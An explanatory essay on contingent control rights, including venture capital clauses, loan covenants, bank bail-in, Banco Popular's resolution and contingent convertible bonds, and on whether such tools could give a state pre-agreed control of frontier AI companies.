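# Bail-in, golden shares and trust-held control as ways to give a state pre-agreed control of AI companies

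## How control of a company works and how it can be made conditional

Some legal instruments transfer control of a company when a specified event occurs, or provide a veto that can be used if it does. In a bail-in, a public authority writes down a failing bank's debt or converts it into shares. A contingent convertible bond is written down or converted under its own terms once the bank weakens to a set point. Golden shares, which the British government kept in some of the companies it privatized, give a state vetoes or other powers over a company it no longer owns. More recently, some AI companies have given special shares or appointment rights to trusts and foundations to protect the company's stated mission against pressure for profit.

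A government might want to hold a special share in a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The share would carry no real claim on profits and would give the state powers only after an agreed event, such as a serious accident. This dormant state share is hypothetical, and whether it could work depends a good deal on how control of any company works.

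### Shares, votes and boards

People who put money into a company usually either lend to it or buy shares, which entitle them to a portion of whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001), a survey of the economics of such deals, describes how power is usually divided between the two groups. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which has the legal right to take the key decisions. Lenders do not choose directors, but ordinary debt gives them a conditional form of control, because if the company fails to repay, they can seize its assets or push it into bankruptcy, where they often acquire some of the powers of owners.

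The board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the company's strategy. Shareholders vote on a few matters, typically the election of directors and sometimes large acquisitions or sales of assets. Whoever can elect a majority of the board controls the company for most purposes.

A company can issue several classes of share with different rights, so votes need not be proportional to profits. Suppose it has 90 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 founder's shares with ten votes each, and every share receives the same dividend. The founder then has 10% of the profits but a majority of the votes, 100 out of 190. The extreme case is a control-only share, which carries votes or the power to appoint directors but no meaningful claim on profits. Anthropic's share classes rely on this separation of control from profits.

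A control right is the legal power to decide something about a company. It can be a veto, which lets its holder block a decision, or a power to direct, which lets its holder make one. Someone with a veto over the sale of a company can prevent a sale indefinitely, but cannot order the company to stop a project or replace its chief executive. To do that, the holder needs votes, board seats, or something the company wants enough to bargain for.

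### Five terms of a conditional right

A contingent control right is a control right that begins, ends or changes hands when a stated event occurs. Five terms describe any such right. The holder is the party that gains the power. The trigger is the event that activates the right, and the determiner is the person or body that decides whether the trigger has occurred. The fourth term is the set of powers the holder gains, and the fifth is the price and duration, meaning what the holder gave for the right and when it lapses.

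A clause from a venture capital contract and a loan covenant are two common examples of how the terms are used. In a venture capital contract, specialist investors agree to buy shares in a young company. A loan covenant is a condition that a borrower must meet for as long as the loan lasts.

| Term | Venture capital clause | Loan covenant |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The investors | The lender |
| Trigger | The company's net worth falls below a set figure | The borrower's net worth falls below a set figure |
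| Determiner | The company reports the figure; a court can settle a dispute | The borrower reports the figure; a court can settle a dispute |
| Powers gained | Three more seats on the board | The right to demand the whole loan back at once |
| Price and duration | Part of the bargain over the shares; usually ends when the company lists on a stock exchange | Part of the bargain over the loan; ends when the borrower repays |

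In both examples the determiner has little to decide, because the trigger is a number in a set of accounts. The determiner matters much more when the trigger is vaguer. If a clause took effect when a company became "dangerous", whoever decided what that word meant would have most of the power.

The terms of shares can also depend on outside events, within limits that Delaware law sets for the many US companies incorporated there.

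### Why control might move with circumstances

*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) makes the best-known argument for conditional control. It considers a founder who has a project but no money, and an investor who can fund it. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the founder also cares about private benefits, such as the satisfaction of running the project or the reputation it brings. They cannot foresee or describe every future situation, so they cannot write a contract that specifies the right action in each one, but they can agree in advance on who will decide.

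A small example shows why that choice matters. After some time, the company must either close or continue. Closing always pays the investors 70. Continuing pays them 60 in good times and 30 in bad times, and gives the founder a private benefit worth 30 in either case.

| | Closing: total (all to investors) | Continuing: investors | Continuing: founder | Continuing: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good times | 70 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
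| Bad times | 70 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The company should continue in good times, when continuing is worth 90 to the two parties combined and closing is worth 70, and close in bad times, when continuing is worth only 60 and closing is still worth 70. The founder gains 30 from continuing and nothing from closing, so a founder in control always continues. The investors get 70 from closing but only 60 from continuing in good times and 30 in bad times, so investors in control always close. If the parties cannot renegotiate, permanent control by either side therefore gives the wrong result in one of the two cases. A contract that gives the founder control in good times and the investors control in bad times gives the right result in both.

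If good and bad times are equally likely, the average total is 75 under the founder, 70 under the investors and 80 under conditional control. Conditional control can also make it possible to raise the money in the first place. The investors can expect 45 on average if the founder always decides and 65 if control is conditional, so a project that costs 60 to start could find backers under the conditional contract but not under permanent founder control.

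Renegotiation weakens the argument but does not remove it. Suppose the founder is in charge in bad times. The investors would gain 40 from closure, so they could pay the founder between 30 and 40 to agree to it. The company would then close, as it should, but the investors would get at most 40 in bad times and 50 on average, still too little for a project that costs 60. If the investors are instead in charge in good times, bargaining fails altogether. The founder would have to pay them 10 to keep the company open, but has no cash and cannot pay with the private benefit, which is not money. Hart treats this shortage of wealth as the main obstacle to fixing the problem later by agreement. A large AI company is not penniless like the founder, so this part of the argument applies to it less well.

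The contract also needs a trigger that a court could check. In *Financial Contracting*, lecture notes that work through the model, Goldstein explains that the parties may be unable to prove whether times are good or bad. They must then rely on a signal, and conditional control comes close to the ideal only if that signal is very accurate. The example gives a rough idea of how accurate it must be. A false alarm, which lets the investors close in good times, wastes 20, while a missed case, which lets the founder continue in bad times, wastes 10. If the signal is wrong equally often in both directions, conditional control beats permanent founder control only while the error rate is below one in three.

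The 1992 result is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, a short comment on the article, showed that the article's main finding about contingent control holds only if an additional condition is met. The model is probably best read as showing that conditional control can beat both permanent arrangements, not that it generally does.

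### Conditional control in venture capital

Venture capital is a natural place to look for such contracts because it matches a founder who needs money with a few investors who have it. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) examines the contracts behind 213 investments that 14 American venture capital firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. The sample is not random, because Kaplan and Stromberg already had a relationship with the firms that supplied it.

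Profit shares, votes and board seats were negotiated separately in the contracts. Employees and other small holders had a share of the votes roughly half the size of their share of the profits. Investors held a majority of board seats in 25% of the investments and founders in 14%. In the remaining 61%, neither side had a majority, so directors acceptable to both held the deciding votes.

Conditional terms were common but far from universal. In 18% of the investments, the investors would gain control of the board if the company did badly. Voting control could change hands depending on later events in 18% of investments, some of them the same ones, and in 25% of first investments. Some triggers were financial. In one contract, the investors took voting control if earnings before interest and taxes fell below an agreed amount. Other triggers were non-financial. One contract gave the investors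 a majority of the board if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. Founders could also hold conditional rights. One could veto any sale of the company for three years, provided that revenue and profit reached at least 80% of the levels in the business plan.

Control could also move back. Under the terms of about 95% of the investments, the investors' special shares became ordinary ones, and lost their extra powers, if the company listed on a stock exchange at a high enough price. The median threshold was three times what the investors had paid.

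These figures show that private parties write contingent control rights and tie them to a wide range of events. Whether the rights do any good remains unclear from this study, because Kaplan and Stromberg examined the terms of the contracts and did not measure the companies' later performance. The investors also had unusually simple interests. They wanted financial returns and, in the study's words, received "few or no private benefits of control". A government's interests would be more complicated, because its officials might gain politically from directing a prominent company. The model does not show that officials would use control well just because the trigger had been met.

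In these contracts, control passes to the investors after failure and returns to the founder after success. Hart points out that the theory does not require this. A founder might be the wrong person to run a company that has grown very quickly, in which case control should move away from the founder after success. One possible reason contracts avoid such terms is that founders would have little incentive to work towards an outcome that made them lose the company. They might even manipulate the accounts to make a good outcome look bad. This is a problem for a dormant state share, because the event that most worries a government could be a technical success, such as a model with dangerous new abilities. A company that would lose control on reaching that point would have a reason to conceal it.

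### What lenders do when a borrower breaks a covenant

Most evidence on how conditional rights are used in practice comes from bank loans. A financial covenant requires the borrower to keep an accounting figure above or below a set threshold. A borrower that breaks the covenant is in default even if it has made every payment on time, and the lender may demand the whole loan back.

Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, measured how breaking a loan covenant affects a firm's investment. They used US loans made between 1994 and 2005 with covenants on either net worth or the current ratio, which compares short-term assets with short-term debts. The net worth sample had 1,100 firms and the current ratio sample had 499. Struggling firms would cut investment anyway, so the study used the covenant's sharp threshold to separate the effect of a breach from the effect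 of the firm's existing problems. If a covenant requires net worth of $1 billion, a firm with $0.95 billion differs little from one with $1.05 billion, except that its lender has gained new rights.

After a breach, capital spending fell by about 1% of the firm's capital stock per quarter, a drop of 13% from its earlier level. Firms new to their lender cut spending by 1.7% of capital, and firms with a long-standing lender by only 0.2%. This suggests lenders used the right mostly where they had least reason to trust the management. Chava and Roberts warn against reading the fall in itself as good or bad, since a lender can stop both wasteful and worthwhile projects.

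Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, the working version of an article published in 2012, studied a wider set of consequences. They searched the filings of 8,945 non-financial US firms from 1997 to 2008 and found 4,412 new breaches. Among firms in the S&P 1500, an index of larger companies and the only firms covered by the dismissal figures, about 1.5% dismissed their chief executive in any quarter before a breach. The rate doubled to 3% in the quarter of the breach and reached nearly 4% in the next. With controls for performance, a breach still raised the chance of a dismissal within a year by almost four percentage points.

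The firms then tended to recover. In the year after a breach, their operating cash flow as a share of assets was 2.7 percentage points higher than at firms that had suffered similar declines. Their share prices fell in the month the breach was reported, then beat their benchmark by about 5% a year for two years. In the published article, Nini and colleagues conclude that lenders' actions raise the value of the average firm that breaks a covenant. Part of the improvement could be a natural rebound after a bad spell. They tested for this and rejected it as the explanation, but had no experiment to settle the matter. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms*, a study of individual workplaces by Ersahin, Irani and Le, also supports this conclusion. Using US census data, they found that job cuts and closures after a breach fell on side businesses and less productive sites.

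Lenders get these results by waiving the breach in return for concessions, and almost never demand the money back. When Digital Generation Systems, a US company, broke a covenant in 2005, its lenders granted a waiver but cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate and halved the capital spending it was allowed. Lenders press for management changes less formally, because the law can make them liable if they interfere directly in running a firm. They let it be known that a new chief executive or an outside restructuring expert would make the next waiver easier to obtain. All of this depends on the threat to withdraw money that the company needs. A state with a control-only share would have no loan to recall, so it would have to use its votes or vetoes openly, and the covenant studies contain no evidence about that.

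Lenders have also had many chances to adjust their triggers. Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023), in *Losing Control?*, treat a covenant as a test that can raise a false alarm or miss a real case. More than half of the breaches they studied led to no important change to the loan. When the test missed a case, and a firm went bankrupt without first breaching a covenant, creditors recovered 7 to 11 percentage points less of what they were owed. Between 1997 and 2019 the share of public firms reporting a breach each year fell by roughly 70%, partly because lenders and borrowers agreed on looser terms. The share of healthy borrowers that breached a covenant fell from over 5% to under 0.5%, and the share of distressed borrowers that did so fell from above 70% to about 50%. Lenders and borrowers had accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms, and they had the experience of thousands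 of loans to guide them. A government that set a trigger for a handful of AI developers would have almost no record to learn from, and would probably not know for years whether it had chosen a bad threshold.

The holder's own situation affects how it uses the right. Chodorow-Reich and Falato (2018), in *The Loan Covenant Channel*, examined supervisory data on bank loans during the financial crisis. More than a third of the loans breached a covenant in 2008 and 2009, and banks in worse health were more likely to respond by cutting the borrower's credit. The same clause could therefore have different consequences for two similar borrowers, depending on the health of their banks. With a dormant state share, the holder would be the government in office when the trigger occurred, which might not be the one that negotiated the share. Its fiscal troubles, elections or foreign disputes at the time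 could affect how it used the share.

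## How bail-in turns a failing bank's debt into ownership

In a bail-in, a failing bank's lenders can become its owners, whereas a lender whose borrower breaks a covenant gains bargaining power but remains a lender. A public body called the resolution authority writes down the bank's debt or converts it into shares, and cancels the existing shares or takes them from their holders. Resolution is the legal term for the authority's handling of the failure.

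Governments created the bail-in power after the financial crisis of 2007–09. A court can take years to sell an ordinary bankrupt company's assets and pay its creditors, but a large bank has to process payments and return deposits every day. During the crisis, governments therefore used public money to keep failing banks open. In Britain this came to £137 billion, according to the Bank of England's *Executing bail-in* (2021). Bail-in is meant to keep a failing bank open at its investors' expense instead.

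The European Union's *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets out the rules that member states must put into national law. The Bank of England's *Operational guide to bail-in resolution* (2026) explains how the Bank would carry out a bail-in. Britain has had the tool since 2013 but had never used it when the guide appeared in April 2026, and bail-ins are rare everywhere, so much of the procedure is untested.

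### When an authority may act

The directive sets three conditions. The first is that the bank is "failing or likely to fail". Normally the bank's supervisor decides this after consulting the resolution authority, though a country may let the resolution authority decide as well. Any one of four circumstances is enough:

- The bank is breaching the requirements of its licence, or soon will, seriously enough to justify withdrawing it. Losses that use up most of its capital are one example.
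- Its assets are worth less than its liabilities, or soon will be.
- It cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or soon will be unable to.
- It needs extraordinary public support, with some exceptions for precautionary help to solvent banks.

The second condition is that no private rescue or ordinary supervisory measure has a reasonable prospect of preventing the failure in time. The third is that resolution is necessary in the public interest. Resolution must serve aims such as keeping critical services running or protecting public funds, and must do so better than ordinary insolvency would.

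This trigger is much less mechanical than a loan covenant. The words "likely to fail" let the authorities act on a forecast, before the bank has run out of money. Acting early makes sense because depositors would probably flee a bank long before anyone could prove it insolvent. But relying on a forecast also gives whoever decides that the bank is failing real discretion.

Valuation is the main check on that discretion. Before the authority acts, someone independent of the bank and of every public body must value the bank's assets and liabilities. If there is no time for this, the authority can rely on a provisional valuation that includes a buffer for further losses. A full valuation follows, and if it is higher than the provisional one, the authority may restore part of the creditors' claims.

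Managers also have a legal duty to tell the supervisor when they believe their bank is failing or likely to fail. A dormant state share in an AI company would need a similar duty, because the company would have an incentive to hide any event that would activate the share. The duty is probably easier to enforce in banking, where supervisors already see the accounts, than in AI, where only a few employees might have seen a dangerous capability.

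### Who bears the losses

Shareholders lose first, followed by holders of Additional Tier 1 and Tier 2 instruments, two kinds of debt that count towards a bank's required capital because they can absorb losses. Other subordinated debt, which ranks behind ordinary claims in insolvency, is next, and senior bonds and other unsecured claims are last. The authority may not convert one class of debt while leaving a lower class largely untouched, and creditors of the same rank normally lose the same proportion of their claims. Investors rely on this order. This is partly why it was so contentious when Switzerland wrote off some of Credit Suisse's bonds in 2023 while the bank's shareholders still received something.

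Some claims are exempt, including insured deposits (in Britain, up to £120,000 per person at each bank), secured debts, wages, and bills from essential suppliers such as IT firms. In exceptional circumstances the authority can spare other claims too, for instance to stop panic spreading to other banks. The remaining creditors may then lose more, or a resolution fund financed by the banking industry may help. The fund can normally contribute only after shareholders and creditors have absorbed losses equal to at least 8% of the bank's total liabilities and capital, and its contribution is normally limited to 5% of the same total.

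The authority must work out how much debt to write off to bring the bank's net worth back up to zero. It must also work out how much more debt to convert into shares so that the bank again has enough capital to meet the terms of its licence for at least a year and to keep the confidence of the markets.

A simple balance sheet shows both steps. The bank has assets of 100, funded by deposits of 70, senior debt of 15, subordinated debt of 5 and equity of 10. It then loses 12.

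| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the write-down | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Deposits | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Senior debt | 15 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Subordinated debt | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Equity | 10 | −2 | 0 | 9 |

The loss wipes out the equity of 10, and the authority writes off 2 of the subordinated debt to cover the rest. The bank is no longer insolvent, but it has no capital, so even a small further loss would make it insolvent again. The authority therefore converts the remaining 3 of subordinated debt and 6 of the senior debt into new equity of 9. This restores the bank's capital to about 10% of its assets without raising new money. The former subordinated creditors now own a third of the bank, and the senior creditors own two thirds.

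Those proportions apply if each unit of debt converts into the same number of shares. The directive also allows different rates, as long as senior creditors get the better rate. If each unit of senior debt converted into two shares and each unit of subordinated debt into one, the senior creditors would hold 12 of the 15 shares, or 80% of the bank.

Bail-in works only if the bank has enough debt that can be converted into shares. If the bank had funded itself with deposits of 90 and equity of 10, it would have had no bonds to convert, and the same loss would have left depositors, or whoever insured them, 2 short. Regulators therefore require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital and convertible debt. The Bank of England sets this minimum as the sum of an amount to absorb losses and an amount to rebuild capital afterwards.

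Statutes also deal with legal obstacles to bail-in long before a crisis. Under the European Union directive, countries must make sure that shareholders cannot block the issue of new shares, and can require banks to keep enough shares authorized for the purpose. Debt contracts governed by non-EU law must generally include a clause in which the creditor accepts bail-in. The bank's business partners may not cancel their contracts merely because the authority has stepped in, as long as the bank keeps meeting its obligations. A state that wanted a dormant share in an AI company would face similar obstacles, including shareholder consent, foreign contracts and clauses that let partners leave after a change of control.

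### The creditor safeguard

Bail-in takes people's property without their consent, so the law limits their losses. No shareholder or creditor may lose more than they would have if the bank had entered ordinary insolvency when the authorities decided to resolve it. Afterwards, an independent valuer estimates what each class would have received in an insolvency, ignoring any public support, and compares this with what the class received in the resolution. In the EU, the resolution fund pays any shortfall.

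Suppose that all deposits rank ahead of other debt, and that liquidators could have sold the bank's remaining assets for only 80 because buyers pay less in a forced sale. Depositors would have received 70, leaving 10 for the senior creditors, who were owed 15. Subordinated creditors and shareholders would have received nothing. In the bail-in, the senior creditors are still owed 9 and gain two thirds of the shares, so they are no worse off as long as those shares are worth at least 1. The subordinated creditors cannot be worse off, whatever their shares are worth.

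If the liquidators could instead have sold the assets for the full 88, senior creditors would have received 15 and subordinated creditors 3. If the market valued the new shares at only half their book value, 4.5 in total, bail-in would leave the senior creditors with 12 and the subordinated creditors with 1.5. The fund would owe them the difference, 3 and 1.5 respectively.

The protection therefore depends heavily on a valuer's estimate of an insolvency that never happened. A pessimistic estimate can reduce compensation to nothing, so the valuer has almost as much influence over compensation as the authority has over the bank.

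### Temporary control and lasting ownership

In a bail-in, a state authority directs the failing bank for a limited time, but the bank's former creditors, not the state, become its owners.

The Bank of England expects to have about three months to prepare, if circumstances allow, and would probably carry out the takeover over a weekend. All the ordinary shares would pass, without payment, to a depositary that holds them on trust, which could be a commercial bank or the Bank of England itself. The Bank of England would either vote the shares directly or appoint an administrator to do so. The administrator might run the firm as chief executive or only oversee its existing directors, but would answer to the Bank of England either way.

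The directive gives EU authorities similarly broad control. They can exercise all the powers of the shareholders and the board, while the shareholders' votes are suspended. They must also replace the senior management, unless keeping some of it would help the resolution. Under the directive, resolution authorities do not count as directors, so they avoid the legal risk that deters ordinary lenders from giving direct orders.

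Creditors do not receive their shares immediately, because the final valuation takes time. Under the British plan, they first get an interim right to whatever shares or cash they are eventually found to be owed. This right may be a tradable certificate or a simpler, non-tradable entitlement. Within a month, the bank must produce a plan to address the causes of its failure and become viable again. Once the valuations are complete, the Bank of England announces how many shares, if any, each class will receive, and then transfers them.

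The process ends with the bank back under private control. It should normally take no more than six months, although a complicated case could take longer. A creditor due to receive a large stake also needs regulatory approval, and the supervisor can withhold the creditor's voting rights until it has completed its checks.

The European Union directive gives governments a separate power to take a bank into temporary public ownership, but only as a last resort, in a systemic crisis and after investors have borne losses of at least 8% of total liabilities. The government must then run the bank commercially and return it to private hands as soon as conditions allow.

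The United States has a different method for its largest financial groups. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can take charge of a failing parent company and, instead of replacing its owners as bail-in does, move its valuable businesses into a new bridge company. Shareholders and many creditors keep only their claims on the old company, though the creditors may later receive shares in the new one.

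The EU has a bridge tool too. The authority controls the bridge institution, approves its strategy and appoints or approves its board. It must normally close or sell the institution within two years, though it can extend the deadline by a year at a time. Employees keep their right to resign after a transfer. That may be tolerable for a bank, but an AI developer could lose much of its value if its leading researchers left.

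### Banco Popular and ABLV

The best-known European case was a variation on this procedure. On 7 June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, which handles the failure of the euro area's largest banks, adopted a resolution scheme for Banco Popular in Spain. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-687/23* (2025), the scheme reduced the bank's share capital to zero, converted its Tier 2 debt into new shares and transferred those shares to another Spanish bank, Banco Santander.

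Legally, this was a sale of the bank combined with the use of a separate power under the directive, distinct from the bail-in tool, to write down and convert capital instruments. Investors bore the losses much as they would in a bail-in, but the former bondholders did not keep the bank. Creditors become lasting owners only if the authority keeps the bank independent, because a sale gives control to the buyer.

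Former shareholders asked the EU's General Court to annul the scheme, but the court dismissed their cases in full on 1 June 2022, according to Agence Europe's *General Court of EU dismisses appeals against Banco Popular resolution scheme*. The court also rejected a claim for damages and ordered the applicants to pay costs, according to the Single Resolution Board's *SRB statement on EU Court judgments related to the Banco Popular Español*.

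A second group of cases concerned the creditor safeguard. The Single Resolution Board had compared the investors' losses with what they would have lost in an insolvency and decided to pay no compensation. The General Court upheld that decision on 22 November 2023, Agence Europe reported. The court also rejected the investors' challenge to the valuer's independence, according to the board.

Other investors tried to undo their original purchases or claim damages for them. In 2022 and 2024, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against those who had sued after the resolution. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union distinguishes between actions brought by shareholders* lists these judgments. In September 2025 the court decided that investors who had sued before the resolution could still enforce their claims against Santander. It treated those claims as "accrued rights",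 according to MLex's *Banco Popular bondholder lawsuits can proceed against Santander, EU top court says* (2025).

The transfer of control took effect in 2017. The General Court ruled on its legality in 2022, and in 2025 the Court of Justice was still deciding who could sue Santander. Courts could review the decision and might have awarded money, but Santander had already owned the bank for years. A similar delay would be more troubling for a dormant state share in an AI company, because a few months of control could be enough to make irreversible changes.

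Authorities can also decide not to use the power. When the Latvian bank ABLV collapsed in 2018, the Single Resolution Board did not adopt a resolution scheme, which left the bank to be wound up under national law. ABLV challenged the decision and lost its final appeal in December 2025 (MLex, *ABLV loses ECJ appeal over Single Resolution Board's no-resolution decision*, 2025). According to the Single Resolution Board, the Court of Justice confirmed that the board can make such a decision without the approval of any other EU institution.

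Authorities often decline to use resolution. An official European Union text describes the framework as "seldom resorted to" and says that governments still use taxpayers' money, often through national measures for smaller banks. It attributes this to poor incentives and authorities' wide discretion in judging the public interest. The EU has since amended the directive to bring more small and medium-sized banks into the framework. Member states have until 11 May 2028 to put the changes into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Early intervention measures, conditions for resolution and funding of resolution action (BRRD3)*. This record suggests that a government with a dormant share might also fail to use it when the trigger occurred, especially if a less disruptive option were available.

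### The terms of a bail-in, and what an AI company lacks

Bail-in creates two contingent control rights, one temporary and one lasting.

| Term | The authority's control | The creditors' ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The resolution authority | Creditors who receive shares for their debt |
| Trigger | The bank is failing or likely to fail, no alternative would work in time, and resolution is in the public interest | The authority converts their claims |
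| Determiner | Usually the supervisor for the first condition and the resolution authority for the others | The resolution authority, guided by an independent valuation |
| Powers gained | Those of the shareholders and the board | Ordinary shareholders' rights, including votes for directors |
| Price and duration | No payment; in Britain, normally up to six months | The debt they give up; no time limit |

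The creditors' column has no obvious counterpart at a thriving AI company, because conversion presupposes losses. In the example, the bank's shares were already worthless, and it had bonds that the authority could turn into shares. An AI developer might be dangerous while its shares were worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and it might have little debt to convert. It could spend more than it earned for years and still be valuable, as long as investors expected large profits later. The creditor safeguard would also work against the state. Shareholders of a failed bank can often receive nothing because they would have received nothing in insolvency, but the owners of a solvent company would keep everything if the state did not intervene, so the state might have to compensate them. The authority's column is a more useful model, since a law could give a public body temporary control of a company,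 with a set procedure for returning it, without converting any debt.

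## Contingent convertible bonds and their triggers

A contingent convertible bond, or CoCo, differs from a bail-in because its own contract sets the trigger and the terms of conversion, so investors accept the possible loss when they buy. A dormant state share could also be based on a contract if the state and the company negotiated its terms in advance.

Between 2009 and the end of 2022, more than 360 banks issued over $714 billion of CoCos, according to *Creditors, Shareholders, and Losers In Between* (Choi and Zhang, 2025). Investors often call CoCos AT1 bonds because most belong to the Additional Tier 1 class of capital.

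Some CoCos turn into shares when triggered. Others lose some or all of their value, which strengthens the bank but gives the bondholders no votes. These write-down bonds made up 55% of the issues in one sample, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds*.

### When conversion transfers control

Suppose a bank has 100 million shares and €500 million of CoCos that convert at €2.50 a share. Conversion creates 200 million new shares, so the former bondholders own two thirds of the bank and can elect its board. At €10 a share, conversion would create only 50 million new shares, so the bondholders would own a third and the old shareholders would keep control. In this example, the bondholders gain a majority at any conversion price below €5.

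A majority of the votes is useful only if its holders act together. CoCo investors may be hundreds of funds that want to sell their new shares quickly. The bonds exist mainly to absorb losses, and the votes are a by-product.

John Coffee, a legal scholar whom Choi and Zhang list among the early supporters of CoCos, proposed a version in 2010 that gave voting rights a larger role. Part of a large bank's debt would convert, at points set in advance, into preferred shares, which receive a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Missed dividends would accumulate. Holders could not exchange their shares for ordinary ones, but they could vote.

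Coffee worried that shareholders press banks to borrow more because borrowing is the easiest way to raise profits. Regulators resist this pressure after a crisis but relax as memories fade. Preferred shareholders would have their own reasons to resist it, and they would gain their votes only as the bank approached insolvency.

Suppose the bank's assets exceed its other debts by 25. The preferred shareholders have a claim to 15 of this, and the ordinary shareholders own the remaining 10. The bank can take a gamble with an equal chance of gaining or losing 20.

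| | Preferred shareholders | Ordinary shareholders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Gamble succeeds | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Gamble fails | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Average with gamble | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The gamble adds nothing to the bank's average value, but ordinary shareholders would vote for it and preferred shareholders against it. Preferred shareholders could also be too cautious. If success brought a gain of 30 instead of 20, the gamble would raise the bank's average value, but preferred shareholders would still oppose it because they would receive none of the extra profit.

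Coffee's proposal is closer to a dormant state share than an ordinary CoCo is, because it is meant to bring in voters with different interests at a dangerous moment. But Coffee relied on the new voters' financial stake to make them careful. A state with a control-only share would have no such stake, so law or politics would have to make it careful.

### Accounting, market and regulatory triggers

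Most CoCos have an accounting trigger, usually a minimum ratio of the bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier assets count for more). *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2010) gives several early examples. Bonds that Lloyds issued in 2009 would convert if its ratio fell to 5%, while Rabobank chose 7% for an issue in 2010. A bond can also have more than one trigger. The notes that Credit Suisse issued in February 2011 would convert if its ratio fell to 7% or if the Swiss banking regulator decided they should.

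Many academics have argued for a third kind of trigger, a fall in the market price of the bank's shares.

| | Accounting ratio | Share price | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, because accounts often recognize losses late | Fast, because prices reflect expected losses | Fast in principle, but officials may hesitate |
| Manipulation | Managers can make the accounts look better | Traders can try to push the price up or down | Banks and politicians can put pressure on officials |
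| Discretion | Limited to accounting judgements | None once the parties have agreed the terms | Wide |

Accounting triggers can act very late. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland reports that US commercial banks that failed in the financial crisis cost an average of around 25% of their assets, yet on average their accounts still showed positive capital when regulators closed them. Managers can add to the delay. Sundaresan and Wang cite Lehman Brothers, which used short-term transactions to make its balance sheet look smaller before it collapsed in 2008.

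A regulator can use information that has not yet reached a bank's accounts, but may be reluctant to act on it. Choi and Zhang give the example of the countercyclical capital buffer, which the US Federal Reserve can use to make banks build up extra capital in good times but has never activated. They expect regulators to be bolder in an emergency, and point out that US authorities protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank within days of the run in March 2023. If they are right, a government might use a dormant state share after a sudden accident but hesitate over a danger that grew slowly.

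### Why a share price can be a circular trigger

A trigger based on the bank's share price seems to avoid relying on accounts that arrive late or officials who hesitate to act. But conversion changes the value of each share, so the share price depends on whether investors expect conversion, and conversion depends on the share price. Sundaresan and Wang showed that this can leave a bank with two possible share prices or none.

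Suppose a bank has 10 shares and a CoCo with a face value of 2, due for repayment today. The CoCo converts into shares if the share price is 1 or lower. Net assets here means what is left for the CoCo holders and shareholders after the bank pays its other debts. If the CoCo does not convert, the bank repays the 2 from its net assets, and the rest is split among the 10 shares. If it converts, the bank repays nothing, but the net assets are split among more shares.

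| Net assets | New shares on conversion | Price without conversion | Price with conversion | Consistent prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 5 | (12.5 − 2) ÷ 10 = 1.05 | 12.5 ÷ 15 = 0.83 | Both |
| 11.5 | 1 | (11.5 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.95 | 11.5 ÷ 11 = 1.05 | Neither |

With net assets of 12.5, either expectation about conversion is self-fulfilling. Investors who expect no conversion pay 1.05, which is above the trigger, so no conversion occurs. Investors who expect conversion pay only 0.83, which triggers it.

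If net assets are 11.5 and conversion creates only one new share, investors cannot correctly expect either outcome. If they expect no conversion, the price is 0.95, which requires the bond to convert. If they expect conversion, the price rises to 1.05 because one new share replaces a debt of 2, and the bond must not convert at that price.

More generally, a price without conversion is consistent only if net assets are above 12, which is enough to repay the bond and leave each of the 10 shares worth more than the trigger price of 1. A price with conversion is consistent only if net assets are no more than the total number of shares after conversion. With 5 new shares that limit is 15, so two prices are possible when net assets are between 12 and 15. With 1 new share the limit is 11, so no price is possible when net assets are between 11 and 12. Both problems disappear with exactly 2 new shares,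 because at the trigger price they are worth 2, the same amount the bondholders give up.

This solution has two drawbacks. First, many supporters of CoCos want conversion to hurt shareholders so that managers avoid it, but these terms transfer no value away from shareholders at the trigger price. Second, the right number of new shares changes over time. If investors valued the bond at only 1.5 before it was due, 2 new shares would be too generous to the bondholders, and two prices would again be possible when net assets were between 11.5 and 12.

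Bondholders and shareholders would also have a reason to influence the share price. In the example with net assets of 12.5, bondholders receive 2 if their bonds don't convert and shares worth about 4.2 if they do, so they would gain from selling the bank's shares to push the price down, while shareholders would gain from buying to keep it up. Sundaresan and Wang describe a similar contest in 1994–95 over options that paid out if certain Venezuelan bonds reached a set price. A fund that owned the options bought the bonds, and the investment bank that had sold the options tried to hold the price down. At the height of the contest, about 20% of the bonds changed hands and their price rose by 10%.

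Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, later found an error that invalidates the first theorem in the version Sundaresan and Wang published in 2015. They showed that a single price can exist even when conversion benefits bondholders at the shareholders' expense. The example with 5 new shares is still correct for a single date. But if investors can trade continuously before that date, the price can adjust as conversion becomes more likely, which can eliminate the second possible price. The case with no consistent price, in which conversion benefits shareholders, appears harder to resolve.

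Uncertainty can also help produce a single outcome. *Market-Triggered Contingent Capital with Incomplete Information* derives one for a bank whose investors each have only a private estimate of its assets, although public information limits which designs produce it.

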